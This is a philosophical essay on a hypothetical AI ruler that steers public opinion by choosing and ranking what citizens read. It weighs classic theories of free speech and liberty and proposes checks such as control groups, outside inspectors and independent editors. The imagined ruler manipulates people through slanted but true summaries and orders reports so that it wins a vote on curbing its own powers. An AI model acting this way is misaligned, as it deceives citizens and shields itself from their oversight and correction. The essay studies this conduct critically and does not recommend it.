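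Computing power creates a similar dependence. Suppose the rival runs in the ruler's data centres and has the capacity to investigate only one of the 60 measures. It proves that this measure is good, but the ruler then exposes a bad one and keeps its majority for the other 58. The rival has revealed something and is visibly free to criticise, yet people still support 29 bad measures. A rival that could lose its computers for embarrassing the ruler would also have a reason to be less thorough, even if the ruler never threatened it.

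Developers could also make AI assistants less independent of one another during training. If several assistants with different names and personalities learned from the same model, they will probably share many of its errors. Under the jury theorem, they are then closer to one voter than to several.

An independent rival might not have to be as capable as the ruler, though. When researchers slowed a persuasive AI to the pace of champion debaters, it kept about 70% of its effect. If the same held when two advisers argued against each other, a much weaker one could offset most of the stronger one's influence. It would help most with problems that people can check once they are pointed out, such as an arithmetic mistake or a missing report, and least where only another superintelligence could follow the ruler's reasoning.

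People would also need some way to tell independent advisers from dependent ones, because the number of advisers who agree is a poor guide. If ten assistants have all read the same faulty gauge, their answers are no better evidence than one assistant's answer. The same is true of ten neighbours' opinions if a single system wrote them all.

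## Which purposes of free discussion survive steering?

Suppose the citizens argue back and the ruler still gets its way. The teacher has published his essay, his neighbours have replied, and the province supports rationing by household because the ruler wanted it to. Whether the discussion was still worthwhile depends on what it was for. Philosophers have defended free discussion as a way to find the truth, to understand one's own beliefs, to keep rulers in check and to treat people with respect. Steering undermines some of these purposes much more than others.

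### Finding the truth

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argues that nobody is infallible, so anyone who silences an opinion may be silencing a true one. He also explains how fallible people can be confident of anything at all. They correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and they need the discussion to work out what the experience means. We may act on a belief if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has managed to refute it. Even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill's example is Newton's physics, which people could trust because anyone could question it. (Physicists did eventually find it inaccurate, which rather supports him.)

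Under the AI ruler, anyone is still invited to attack the water plan. But Mill says that facts and arguments affect a mind only if someone brings them before it. An objection that hardly anyone reads does little to test what the public believes.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the plan has a serious flaw, and that a year of open discussion would bring such a flaw to public notice 80% of the time. If the year passes and the public has heard of no flaw, the chance that there is one falls to about 12%. Now suppose that under steering only 10% of such flaws would come to public notice. After a year in which the public hears of no flaw, the chance falls only to 37.5%. The lack of objections then gives people very little reason to think the plan is sound, even if it is sound and most of them believe so.

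A defender of the ruler could answer that people can still trust their opinions because the ruler's judgement is good. If it is right about water 95% of the time, people who believe what it steers them towards will be right equally often, and most publics do worse than that by arguing. But then the discussion adds nothing to the ruler's word, and people need some way to know that the 95% figure is correct. We usually learn how reliable an adviser is by comparing its past advice with what happened. If people learn what happened through the ruler's channels, their belief that it is reliable is also untested.

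In *On Liberty*, Mill considers the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius as wise and gentle as any absolute monarch has been. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely thought their religion would break up society. Mill tells anyone who wants to punish an opinion to refrain unless he thinks himself wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius. A superintelligence might be the first ruler with good grounds for thinking so. But Mill also argues that "a being with human faculties" can be sure of being right only where everyone is free to contradict it. The ruler may not be such a being, but its citizens are, so they may have no good reason to be confident in an opinion even when the ruler's greater knowledge gives it one.

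Mill also noticed something close to steering. Near the end of his chapter, he lists the gravest offences in controversy, including suppressing facts or arguments and misrepresenting the other side's opinion. He didn't want the law to punish them, because people constantly commit them in good faith, and he relied on public opinion to condemn them instead. That is reasonable when many writers misrepresent each other and readers can compare their accounts. Public opinion offers much less protection against a single system that writes most of the summaries, because the people who should condemn it know the dispute mainly from those summaries.

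The search for truth survives in part. The few thousand people who received the teacher's full essay can check his table against their own wells. Discussion also works as well as ever on questions the ruler doesn't want to influence, which might be most questions, but people may not be able to tell which ones those are.

### Understanding one's own beliefs

Mill makes a separate argument for when the prevailing opinion is true. If people never have to defend it, he says in *On Liberty*, they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and eventually half forget what it means. He thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who sincerely agreed that the poor are blessed but behaved as their neighbours did. The early Christians, who had enemies to answer, took the same sayings far more seriously.

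Mill thinks that in politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in answering the arguments for its rivals. People who can't answer those arguments, or don't know what they are, have no grounds for preferring their own view. Mathematics is an exception, because all the argument is on one side.

A steering ruler might serve this purpose well by giving every citizen an excellent debating partner, ready at any hour to defend rationing by person more skilfully than the schoolteacher can. Mill came close to asking for this. He expected people to settle more and more questions as knowledge improved, and feared they would then lose the benefit of having opponents. He wanted teachers to find a substitute that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner as strongly as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" would.

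Mill also says that people need to hear the other side from someone who believes it, not just from their own teachers, who add refutations as they go. His reason is that believers make the most persuasive case. An AI that doesn't believe the side it argues may still serve this purpose, because the experiments with champion debaters suggest that an AI can be very persuasive on whichever side it is assigned. Law students learn a great deal from arguing imaginary cases, even though the outcome affects no one.

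The ruler's omissions are a bigger problem. Mill admired the way Socrates questioned people until they saw that they didn't understand their own opinions. He thought less of the disputations in medieval schools, which taught students to argue for their own opinion and against the opposing one, but only from premises they took from authority. The ruler could likewise choose the question and stage an excellent debate between the two official water plans. Citizens would come to understand that question thoroughly, but nobody would ask whether the ruler should be allocating the water, or mention the villages where families take turns at the well.

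The ruler's two aims can also conflict. Someone who fully understands the opposing case may change her mind, and if too many people do, the ruler won't get the outcome it wants. If 70% of the province would support household rationing after a fair debate, the ruler can hold one and still get its way. If only 45% would, it has to weaken the other side, perhaps by giving that side a duller advocate or ending the session early. So citizens are likely to get the best debates on the questions where the ruler least needs to steer opinion.

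Kant wanted more than a good understanding of one's opinions. He wanted people to think for themselves, and the debating partner could help them do that by challenging them. But in a passage Taylor quotes from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant also says that reason has no dictatorial authority. Its verdicts rest only on what free citizens agree to, and any one of them must be free to voice doubts or even to veto the conclusion. A woman who finds a flaw in the ruler's argument during a private session has thought for herself. But her objection works as a veto only if other people hear it and could withhold their agreement because of it, and the ruler controls whether they hear it.

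### Holding power to account

In *The Public Sphere*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1989) defines the public sphere as the part of social life in which people can form a public opinion. Some of this sphere comes into being whenever private individuals meet to discuss matters of general interest without restriction. He excludes the state because public opinion is meant to criticise and control it.

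According to Habermas, a lord in the Middle Ages displayed his power before the people, who had no part in it. In the eighteenth century, private citizens began to argue with the authorities in newspapers that the authorities regulated. They demanded that the ruler's proceedings be public, so that he would have to justify them, but they did not ask for a share of his power. During the 1848 revolution in Paris, people founded 450 clubs and more than 200 journals between February and May.

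Habermas's earlier book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (published in German in 1962), describes how this kind of discussion declined even though nobody banned it. People had once paid for books and theatre tickets, but the conversation about them was free. By the middle of the twentieth century, broadcasters and conference organisers were selling the conversation too, as panel discussions with prearranged rules. There was plenty of debate, but he thought it had become a "tranquilizing substitute for action".

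Companies learned to manufacture public opinion. Habermas traces the practice to Ivy Lee, an American publicist who defended Standard Oil and the Pennsylvania Railroad against reformers. Advertising openly tries to sell something to customers, while public relations addresses people as citizens and presents a private interest as concern for the public good. If it works, people think they have weighed the matter responsibly and reached their own view. Governments and parties adopted the same methods. In the extracts published as *Developmental Pathways in the Disintegration of the Bourgeois Public Sphere*, Habermas describes officials, parties and lobby groups settling matters among themselves and bringing in the public only to applaud.

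The decline may have been smaller than this suggests. Habermas concedes that the older ideal was always partly an ideology, and that its public was a fairly small and well-educated section of the middle class. He also gives little evidence of how much public relations changes what people think. Most of the effects in the experiments with feeds and hidden chatbot remarks were small.

The AI ruler's position is stronger than that of any company Habermas had in mind, because it runs the public discussion in which people are supposed to judge it. It has no selfish interest to disguise. But, as with Kant's freedom of the pen, public criticism can't check a ruler that determines what the public concludes. If it held an election, the votes would mostly reflect opinions it had shaped.

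People could still use public discussion to hold everyone except the ruler to account. A competent ruler wants to know about a corrupt engineer or a leaking water main, so it has good reason to let complaints about them spread. Most everyday problems are of this kind, and many citizens might prefer a ruler that fixed them promptly to the power to vote out one that didn't.

### Respect for speakers and listeners

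In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed the Millian Principle, which limits the reasons a government may give for restricting speech. As Scanlon (2011) explains in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, a government could not appeal to the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs, or to the harm they do because something they heard convinced them that they had reason to act. Scanlon based the principle on the autonomy of listeners, who are entitled to decide for themselves what to believe.

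Taken literally, the principle doesn't apply to the AI ruler, because it limits the justifications for legal restrictions and the ruler doesn't restrict anyone. Suppose the ruler shows the teacher's essay to few people because it thinks readers would draw a false conclusion about the wells. A government that banned the essay for that reason would violate the principle. The ruler acts for the same reason and achieves nearly the same result without passing a law.

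Another part of the 1972 theory covers more of the case. Scanlon judged government policies, including policies of not intervening, by whether they gave people throughout society fair access to the means of expression. The teacher could complain on this ground that his essay reached only people who already agreed with him.

Scanlon later abandoned the Millian Principle because it was too strict. For example, it would undermine laws against false advertising, which protect people from false beliefs. He decided he had been wrong to derive the limits on government from a general idea of autonomy. He came to think they should depend on people's interests as speakers, listeners and bystanders affected by speech, and on how governments are likely to use the power to regulate it.

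Steering affects these interests differently in the province. The teacher wants to persuade his neighbours, or at least let them know what he thinks, but he does neither for most of them. His readers want reliable information, and a benevolent ruler may give them a lot of it. A small child has no part in the debate but must live with the result, and might be better off if the ruler is usually right.

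The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, to whom Scanlon is replying, bases freedom of speech on people's interest in the free development and operation of their own minds. People need to express their thoughts to examine them and decide which ones they hold. On this view, steering could wrong the readers as well as the writer. Scanlon agrees that it is clearly objectionable for a government to spread confusion and disinformation that make its citizens think less well. But he doubts that this violates their freedom of speech, and suggests that the objection may be about freedom of thought. He says he is uncertain where the boundary lies.

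A court in the province might have to decide. The teacher's readers would have no case if the constitution protected only speech. They might have one if it also protected thought, but it would be harder to make than a case about disinformation because the summary they read was accurate. They would have to show that the ruler can interfere with their thinking by telling them the truth.

### Can permitted dissent make the ruler stronger?

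In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that free discussion in a managed society could be worse than useless. He was writing mainly about the United States, where he thought business and government controlled the media and the political vocabulary so thoroughly that debate could no longer change the country's direction. He believed that people who voted, wrote to their senators or demonstrated peacefully strengthened the system by helping to show that it was free.

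Marcuse didn't think this required a conspiracy. If a magazine prints a favourable report on the FBI next to an unfavourable one, it has treated both sides equally, but the favourable report will still probably win because readers already have a good opinion of the FBI. He thought such impartiality protected whatever people had already learned to believe.

His argument fits the province better than it fitted America, because the province's ruler does choose the outcome. A foreign visitor who wonders whether people there are free can read the teacher's essay and conclude that they are. The teacher's neighbours may reason that the critics had their say and failed to convince anyone. A ban would have made them suspicious, just as the sudden block on Instagram led Chinese users to look for ways round it. But the essay reassures people only as long as they think the discussion is independent.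 If they know how the ruler chooses what they read, the essay's publication shows them only that the ruler didn't consider it dangerous.

Marcuse thought people would need liberties such as free speech, even if these had become ineffective, to make them effective again. He also thought democratic tolerance was always more humane than a dictatorship that claimed to educate people in the truth. But he believed that people who had absorbed one slant all their lives would need information slanted the other way. He proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promoted armament, chauvinism or racial discrimination, and from those that opposed extending social security or medical care. In general, he wanted tolerance for left-wing movements and intolerance for right-wing ones, and he acknowledged that this was censorship.

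Someone would have to decide which opinions to suppress. Marcuse would leave this to everyone who has learned to think rationally and independently, and says that there would be very few such people in a thoroughly indoctrinated society. In a 1968 postscript, he answers the charge of elitism by pointing out that a minority of politicians, generals and businessmen already governs, with a poor record, and that Mill himself wanted to give educated people extra votes. None of this explains how the few could know that they had escaped the indoctrination, or how anyone else could check. Marcuse admits that his remedy presupposes the goal it is meant to achieve.

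The AI ruler could borrow Marcuse's whole argument. It could say that advertisers and demagogues had already distorted what people thought about water, and that its own steering only corrected the distortion. It could also claim, with some justification, to be better than any group of intellectuals at telling progress from regression. Anyone who wouldn't accept the argument from the ruler has no good reason to accept it from Marcuse.

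One can reject Marcuse's remedy and still accept his diagnosis, but the diagnosis depends on how completely opinion is controlled. Marcuse thought the control was nearly total. If a ruler could steer opinion only enough to decide the closest disputes, dissent would do more than make the ruler look tolerant.

### What remains in the worst case

| Purpose | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
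| Finding the truth | Checking by people who see the full arguments, and open debate on questions the ruler leaves alone | Good reason to trust a view because the public has heard no refutation of it |
| Understanding one's beliefs | Knowledge and skill gained from hard argument, even in staged debates | Questions the ruler leaves out, and the power to make one's objections count |
| Holding power to account | Complaints about officials and services | An independent verdict on the ruler |
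| Respect for speakers and listeners | Safety from punishment, and the chance to work out one's thoughts by expressing them | A fair chance to reach listeners, and listeners' control over how they form their views |

Even if the ruler decided every public question by steering opinion, the teacher would still understand the wells better because he had measured them and argued about them. He could have learned some of this by keeping a diary, but then no readers would have written to him about mistakes in his table.

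He would also have company, since several thousand people who share his view have read the full essay. Mill describes something similar in the England of his day, where unpopular opinions persisted among small groups of thoughtful people but never affected the country at large. He thought people lost their moral courage by hiding their opinions for fear of losing their livelihoods. The teacher and his readers have no such fear and can be frank with each other. Scanlon quotes Shiffrin's view that people also need to share their thoughts to form full human relationships. Two farmers who argue about the plan over a fence can get to know each other this way, whether or not they have any influence on it. They would get less out of it if they argued by text message and the ruler's assistant wrote half of each message.

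Finally, somebody may need the essay later. Mill denied that truth always defeats persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down every time. Truth's only advantage, he thought, is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can spread. A written record makes rediscovery easier. If the wells fail in the third year of rationing, anyone with a copy of the teacher's table can see whether he predicted it.

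Kant waited until his king had died to publish the reprimand the king had sent him, but an AI ruler may never die. Even so, a successor might replace it, it might change its mind, or people in another country might want to know how the plan worked out. They would all need to be sure that the text was what the teacher actually wrote, so he would be wise to print some copies and send a few abroad.

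## Is steering acceptable if the ruler is benevolent and right?

Suppose the schoolteacher is wrong, and rationing water by person would empty the shallow wells by March. Without steering, most of the province would have voted for it. The AI ruler knew this and saved the wells by choosing what people read. It told no lies and punished nobody. Anyone who objects to the steering has to say what the province lost that mattered more than its water.

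The ruler's defenders can add that courts, governments and publicists have long done similar things, usually with less knowledge and sometimes with worse motives.

### Withholding evidence for people's own good

A judge may stop jurors from hearing hearsay or details of the defendant's past crimes without asking whether they agree, even if the evidence has some bearing on the case. In his 1991 paper "Epistemic Paternalism", the philosopher Alvin Goldman used this practice to challenge a rule that seems hard to deny: if you control the evidence that someone else will use to decide a question, and sharing it takes little effort or expense, you should share everything relevant. The judge breaks this rule to make the jury more likely to reach the truth.

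Philosophers now use the term *epistemic paternalism* for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, explains that consulting people may not work because they are biased and also overestimate their own reasoning. We can see why others should take advice or use aids to reasoning, but not why we should. A ruler that helped only those who asked would therefore miss many who needed help most.

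Steering could have large benefits. If the public gets 80 out of 100 factual questions right without steering and 95 with it, then 15 more decisions about wells, bridges and vaccines will rest on true beliefs. Mill would object that people learn less this way, but that may not matter much to a family without water.

But a courtroom, unlike the province, has public rules of evidence, and lawyers for both sides can dispute how the judge applies them. A rule against hearsay applies whichever side the hearsay would help. The judge should have no stake in who wins, but the ruler summarised the teacher's essay with an outcome in mind. Goldman's example supports filtering out evidence that people tend to misjudge, but not choosing evidence to fit a verdict already decided.

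Ahlstrom-Vij's argument also works only if the person interfering isn't overconfident themselves. The philosopher Croce asks what virtues such a person needs, and applies the answer to groups and institutions. A superintelligence might know its own error rate better than any human expert, but citizens would still have trouble checking it. Checking would matter most on questions where the ruler stood to gain.

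### Can a state argue for its own views?

Governments tell people not to smoke, and few smokers think this makes them unfree. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010), the political theorist Corey Brettschneider defends a much more ambitious role for the state. He argues that a democracy should protect the right of hate groups such as the Ku Klux Klan to speak, because free citizens must be able to hear and reject any political view. But he thinks the state should also argue against these groups, because their views contradict the idea of equal citizenship that justifies their right to speak.

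Brettschneider sets two limits on this "democratic persuasion". The state may not coerce, by which he means threatening a penalty to prohibit an action, expression or belief. It should also condemn only views that are openly hostile to free and equal citizenship or cannot plausibly be reconciled with it. Opponents of affirmative action, for example, can reasonably claim to believe in equality, so the state should not condemn them on behalf of everyone. He leaves open whether the state may also speak on other matters, and suggests health warnings might be permissible.

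The ruler respects the ban on coercion, since the teacher can reject household rationing and say so. But people who believe in equal citizenship can disagree about water shares. At best, the ruler's support for its plan resembles a health warning, which the state may issue but has no duty to issue.

A bigger difficulty is that Brettschneider's state speaks openly. His examples include courts that publish their reasons, and senators who publicly questioned a Supreme Court nominee about his membership of a discriminatory club. Nobody disputed the nominee's right to belong, and everyone could see who was questioning him. A citizen can reject the state's message only if she knows it has sent one, and she receives no message when the ruler moves an essay from first place to ninth. Fox (2016) makes a related criticism, that Brettschneider is not sensitive enough to the dangers of persuasion that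 bypasses people's reason.

Brettschneider also uses the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn's comparison of democracy to a town meeting. The moderator may cut speakers off for running out of time or wandering from the subject, but not for their opinions. The ruler both moderates the meeting and takes a side in the debate. Brettschneider's argument is a good argument for letting the ruler speak, but not for letting it decide who hears the other speakers.

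The ruler could accept this and argue only in the open. It might not lose much influence, since open argument worked better than hidden remarks in Velez and colleagues' experiment. People would then know whom they were disagreeing with, but they still wouldn't be arguing with it as equals.

### Was public opinion ever free of management?

The ruler's defenders can also question whether public opinion was free of steering before the ruler. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to observe, and that others supply much of what goes into those pictures. Edward Bernays, an early public relations adviser, wrote in *Propaganda* (1928) that the people who organise the public's habits and opinions form an "invisible government". He approved of this, arguing that nobody has time to study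 every question and someone has to narrow the choices.

On this view, if the ruler were stopped from steering public opinion, it would still be shaped by newspaper owners, advertisers, party strategists, and companies whose feeds are designed to hold people's attention. They need not care whether the wells run dry. If someone is going to influence the province, its people might prefer a ruler that understands groundwater and wishes them well.

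This is a good answer to anyone who demands a public free from influence, since no such public has ever existed. But Lippmann and Bernays both relied on a division of power that the province lacks. Bernays considered whether committees of wise men should choose people's rulers and direct their conduct, and said society had chosen open competition instead. His propagandists worked for rival companies and causes. Lippmann wanted expert bureaus to gather facts for those who governed, but he thought the experts should be separate from the decision-makers and should not care what the decision-makers chose.

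The AI ruler is more like Bernays's committee of wise men, and it also gathers the facts for its own decisions. So the history of managed opinion may show that influence is unavoidable without showing that a single source of influence is as good as several competing ones. Competing propagandists can all mislead people, but they have reasons to expose one another.

### A power that citizens do not control

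The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the ruler having an unchecked power to steer at all, whereas the objections so far have concerned how it steers. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he gives the example of an employer who can fire workers for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. He says the workers have latitude but not liberty, because they speak by the employer's permission.

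Pettit's ideal is *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. Besides force and threats, he counts it as interference to control the agenda so that an option never comes up, or to manipulate how a person understands an option. A true but slanted summary could therefore count. The victim need not know about the interference. Pettit says corporate bodies and states can hold this kind of power, and his reasoning seems to cover an AI system that has goals and knows what it can do.

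The ruler's good character doesn't solve the problem either. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that Nora would still depend on Torvald's will even if he had nothing but goodwill towards her and regretted his legal power. The people of the province would likewise depend on the ruler's will, even if it used its power kindly.

Every state interferes with its citizens by making and enforcing laws, but Pettit thinks it can do so without dominating them if the citizens jointly control it through elections, courts and protest. An official might observe limits only out of a sense of duty, or because a constitution that the citizens uphold imposes them, and on Pettit's view only the imposed limits protect people from domination. A ruler that promised never to steer, but could break its promise, would still dominate the province.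 If citizens could inspect the ranking, change it and switch it off, their objection would be much weaker, even if the ranking affected their opinions.

### What if the ruler would almost certainly never abuse its power?

Two philosophers of freedom, Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, think the probability of interference is what matters. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) measures people's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, allowing for how likely others are to block each combination. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either one, but probably not both. Unused power also reduces freedom if there is some chance its holder will use it.

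Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, imagines a man strong enough to exploit everyone nearby but firmly unwilling to do so. He is shy and reclusive, and nobody has to adjust their behaviour to please him. Kramer thinks it is a distortion to say that the man has severely reduced his neighbours' freedom, since there is almost no chance that he will interfere with them.

Suppose the AI ruler has a one in 10,000 chance each year of abusing its control of information. Over 50 years, the risk is about 0.5%. If an elected government has a 2% chance each year, the risk over the same period is about 64%. People who care only about the probability of abuse should choose the ruler.

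Pettit would answer that a low probability of interference is a reason to worry less, but that being in someone's power is a separate complaint, however low the probability. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept an awkward consequence of their view, that whether others will interfere with a slave is a matter of likelihood and not part of what slavery means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, critics of views like Pettit's object that interference is never completely impossible. A stranger could stab you on the street, and if that possibility alone made you unfree, nobody would ever be free.

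Defenders of non-domination have therefore tried to say which dangers people can ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal, under which you can ignore the possibility that someone will interfere if public proof that he won't would not significantly change anyone's behavior. If everyone already expects husbands to leave their wives' choices alone, proof that one husband does so changes nothing. But where husbands normally control their wives, the same proof might lead an employer to offer the wife a job, so her husband's power still matters. By this test, the ruler dominates the teacher if proof of the ruler's good character would stop the teacher from sending copies of his essay abroad. Critics reply that the test amounts to ignoring any interference that is unlikely enough.

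*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* challenges Pettit with a different case, in which people regard someone's power over them as consistent with their best interests. Many citizens might see the AI ruler's power that way, but their approval would be weak evidence that they were right, because the ruler would have chosen much of what they had read about it.

Kramer's example also supports only a ruler that could steer opinion but doesn't, because his recluse never uses his strength. An AI ruler that steers with good intentions may be almost certain never to *abuse* its power, but it uses that power every day, whenever it decides who will read the teacher's essay.

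It is harder to say whose freedom this daily steering reduces. Carter thinks obstacles remove a freedom only if they make an action impossible, and he assumes that rational persuasion leaves people free. You are still free to enter a neighbour's garden if you can climb his wall with great effort, but not if you can't climb it at all. By this standard, a slow web page removes no freedom, and a reader who could find the full essay but doesn't bother has lost none. The teacher has lost some, because he can't put the full essay in front of most of the province before the vote. Someone who thinks the readers have also lost something must appeal to a different value, such as their control over how they form their opinions.

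### When the ruler knows the result of every choice

Suppose the ruler accepts all these objections and decides to stop influencing people. The province is about to vote on whether to take away some of the ruler's powers, including its control of the feeds. There are 20 sound reports on the question, ten on each side, and most people will read only the ten their feed puts first. The ruler can predict how the vote would go under each ordering.

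| How the ruler orders the reports | Predicted vote for reducing its powers |
|---|---|
| Newest first | 53% |
| By lot, separately for each reader | 51% |
| Most read first | 48% |
| Strongest evidence first, in the ruler's judgement | 45% |

All four rules are defensible, but the ruler would win under two and lose under the other two. It can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because leaving last month's ranking in place or shutting down the feed would also favour one side, and the ruler would know which one.

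A human editor usually has only a rough idea of how a front page will affect a vote. This makes it easier to be impartial, because an editor can't order stories to produce an effect they can't predict. A ruler with good forecasts lacks that protection. It also can't find out what people would have decided "without influence", since each ranking of the stories leads to a different decision.

People can be influenced and still decide by their own reasons, so this doesn't make every discussion meaningless. But the ruler needs to choose an order in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome it wants.

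#### Foreseeing a result without aiming at it

Moral philosophers often distinguish what a person intends from what he foresees. A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain may foresee that it could shorten her life without intending it to. Similarly, the ruler might put the strongest evidence first because this helps readers, while knowing that it will keep its powers as a result. This would not be steering, because the ruler would not have chosen the order to keep its powers.

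A ruler that did want to keep its powers could choose the same order and give the same explanation. With several respectable rules for ordering the reports, it would nearly always find one that suited it. Inspectors might be able to check whether the program that ranks the reports has access to the forecasts, which would be better evidence than the ruler's word. But whoever chose that program may have first seen how it would rank them.

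Philosophers also disagree about how much intentions matter. Kramer criticises Pettit for having held that only intended obstruction makes people unfree, and argues that obstacles created unwittingly count too. If he is right, good intentions may excuse the ruler without restoring anything the teacher lost.

#### Asking what would have happened to the opposite conclusion

The ruler could instead ask whether it would have shown people the same material if that material had favoured the opposite conclusion. Suppose a well-sourced report finds that the ruler mishandled a flood, and the ranking program places the report twelfth. An inspector could give the program an equally well-sourced version that finds the ruler handled the flood well. If that version comes third, the program has failed the test.

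This test doesn't require equal space for both sides. If 18 of the 20 sound reports had favoured reducing the ruler's powers, a selection that favoured reduction by nine to one could pass. Courts already do something similar when they exclude hearsay from both sides.

Pettit proposes a similar test for states. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your home. The system is acceptable if you have good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, because the proper procedure would have led to it even if no official had been hostile to you. Some officials may have been hostile, as long as their hostility didn't affect the decision. The ruler would pass an equivalent test if its wish to keep its powers made no difference to what people read.

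An inspector who only swaps the reports' conclusions can miss a biased rule. Suppose the ranking favours reports based on official data, which the ruler produces. A critical report and a favourable one would rank alike whenever both used those data, so the rule would pass. The inspector must therefore also ask whether the ruler would have adopted the rule if it had helped the other side. Nobody can observe that directly, but past behaviour gives some evidence. Citizens would have good reason to trust a ruler that had used "strongest evidence first" for five years and lost several votes because of it, and much less reason to trust one that had adopted the rule a week before the vote on its powers.

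#### Drawing lots

The ruler could pick ten of the 20 reports at random for each reader. About a third of readers would then see five from each side, and nearly half would see a split of six to four. Only about one reader in 43 would see a selection as lopsided as eight to two, and half of those selections would favour each side. A steering ruler could give every reader an eight-to-two selection in its own favour.

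However, the ruler can still predict the overall result, because chance evens out over many readers. It also controls what goes into the draw. If its supporters submit the same report 40 times under different titles, someone has to decide which reports are different and remove the duplicates. A random draw also gives a careless report the same prominence as a careful one, so readers may learn less.

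A single draw for the whole province would keep the result unpredictable until the draw took place. Everyone would then read the same ten reports, and the ruler's preference would not affect which ones. But luck might decide the vote instead of the citizens' reasons, and many people would find that hard to accept for a question as important as who governs.

#### Letting someone else choose

The ruler's last option is to let citizens, independent editors or another AI system decide how to order the reports, though the practical ways of doing this raise their own problems. Handing over the choice has a clear advantage when a vote concerns the ruler's powers, because the ruler is a party to the dispute and a judge in that position would have to step aside.

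Human editors would influence the vote too, and they might do it less competently or have aims of their own. But several editors with different aims can check each other, and they probably can't forecast the effect of each ranking as precisely as the ruler can. The ruler must not pick the editors, because it could predict what each would choose. If the ruler let citizens choose their own ranking, their choice might still reflect years of reading what it had shown them.

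In Pettit's distinction between voluntary and imposed limits, lots and the opposite-conclusion test would be voluntary limits if the ruler merely chose to use them, because it could stop whenever it liked. Letting editors choose what people read would also be a voluntary limit if the ruler could take that choice back. For everyday subjects, such as how to clean a well, an opposite-conclusion test with outside inspectors might be enough. When people are deciding whether to limit the ruler, someone else should choose what they read, under an arrangement that the ruler can't cancel.

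### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the dispute between the ruler's defenders and critics is about facts. They may disagree about how much steering would improve people's beliefs, whether advertisers and political parties would mislead people more, how likely the ruler is to abuse its power, or whether an inspector could detect a biased rule. Better evidence could change minds on all of these.

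Suppose the evidence showed that steering raises the public's accuracy from 80% to 95%, that the risk of abuse is one in 10,000 a year, and that every rival would do worse. This would greatly strengthen the paternalist's case, but it wouldn't answer Pettit, who objects to people depending on a will they don't control, even if the results are good. That disagreement is about values, particularly how much accuracy people should give up to keep control over how they form their opinions.

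Pettit's dispute with Kramer and Carter is partly about what freedom is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as unresolved. In human politics, the two sides can often recommend the same institutions. Unchecked rulers are usually more likely to interfere with people, so someone who cares only about the probability of interference also wants elections and independent courts. If an AI ruler were almost certain never to abuse its power, that reason for checks would largely disappear, and people would have to decide whether they wanted checks for their own sake.

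Many citizens would probably take a position between the paternalist's and Pettit's. A farmer might accept five more mistaken decisions in every hundred to keep the ruler from controlling the feeds, but not 15, so her view of steering would depend on which figure was right.

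## What arrangements could keep public discussion independent?

Three years after the water vote, most people in the province agree with most of what the AI ruler does, and they can explain why. This could be because the ruler governed well and people noticed, or because it chose what they read. In either case, a farmer asked whether anyone had steered her would honestly say no, just as most people who wrote with a biased assistant said it hadn't steered them. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to compare the province with something the ruler didn't arrange.

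### A group outside the ruler's channels

The province could pick two groups of 2,000 residents by lot. One group would get news, search and writing tools that the ruler doesn't run, and the other would keep using the ruler's channels as usual. Before each vote, an independent office would ask both groups for their views. If 55% of the group using the ruler's channels supported household rationing and only 45% of the other group did, those channels would almost certainly be responsible, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three points between groups of this size. Eight weeks of hidden chatbot remarks would shift opinion by only about one point. To get the margin of error down to that size, the office would need about 19,000 people in each group.

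Google DeepMind has used this method on a small scale. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or an AI that steered them without such instructions. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the research. But the studies took place in a controlled setting, and the province would have to keep its groups apart for years.

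A gap between the groups would show that the ruler's channels influence people, but not that the ruler is steering them. People who use those channels may understand the wells better. If so, they should also do better on factual questions that anyone can check later, including questions whose answers embarrass the ruler. If they know more than the outside group about everything except the ruler's mistakes, steering is the likelier explanation.

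The best evidence of steering might come when the ruler changes its mind. If it switched to favouring rationing by person, and its readers followed within weeks but the outside group did not, the readers' opinions would seem to depend on the ruler's aim. If new public evidence had caused the switch, the outside group should have changed its view too.

The outside group would still talk to neighbours who use the ruler's feed, so the comparison would understate the ruler's influence. Assigning whole villages instead of individuals would reduce this problem. People would also keep their old habits, just as X users kept following the accounts its algorithm had shown them, so the province should ideally set up the groups before the ruler takes over the channels. And since no ranking is neutral, the province would need several outside groups with different editors. If all of these groups were between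 43% and 47% and only the ruler's readers were at 55%, the editors' biases would be unlikely to explain the gap.

### Published rules and inspectors

The ruler could also publish its ranking rules, so that the schoolteacher could find out why his essay came ninth. Any reader can check a simple rule such as "newest first". But if the rule is "highest quality first" and an AI model scores the quality, the teacher would learn only that his score was low. Publishing the ranking rules also wouldn't explain why the two-sentence summary of his essay mentioned his weakest argument.

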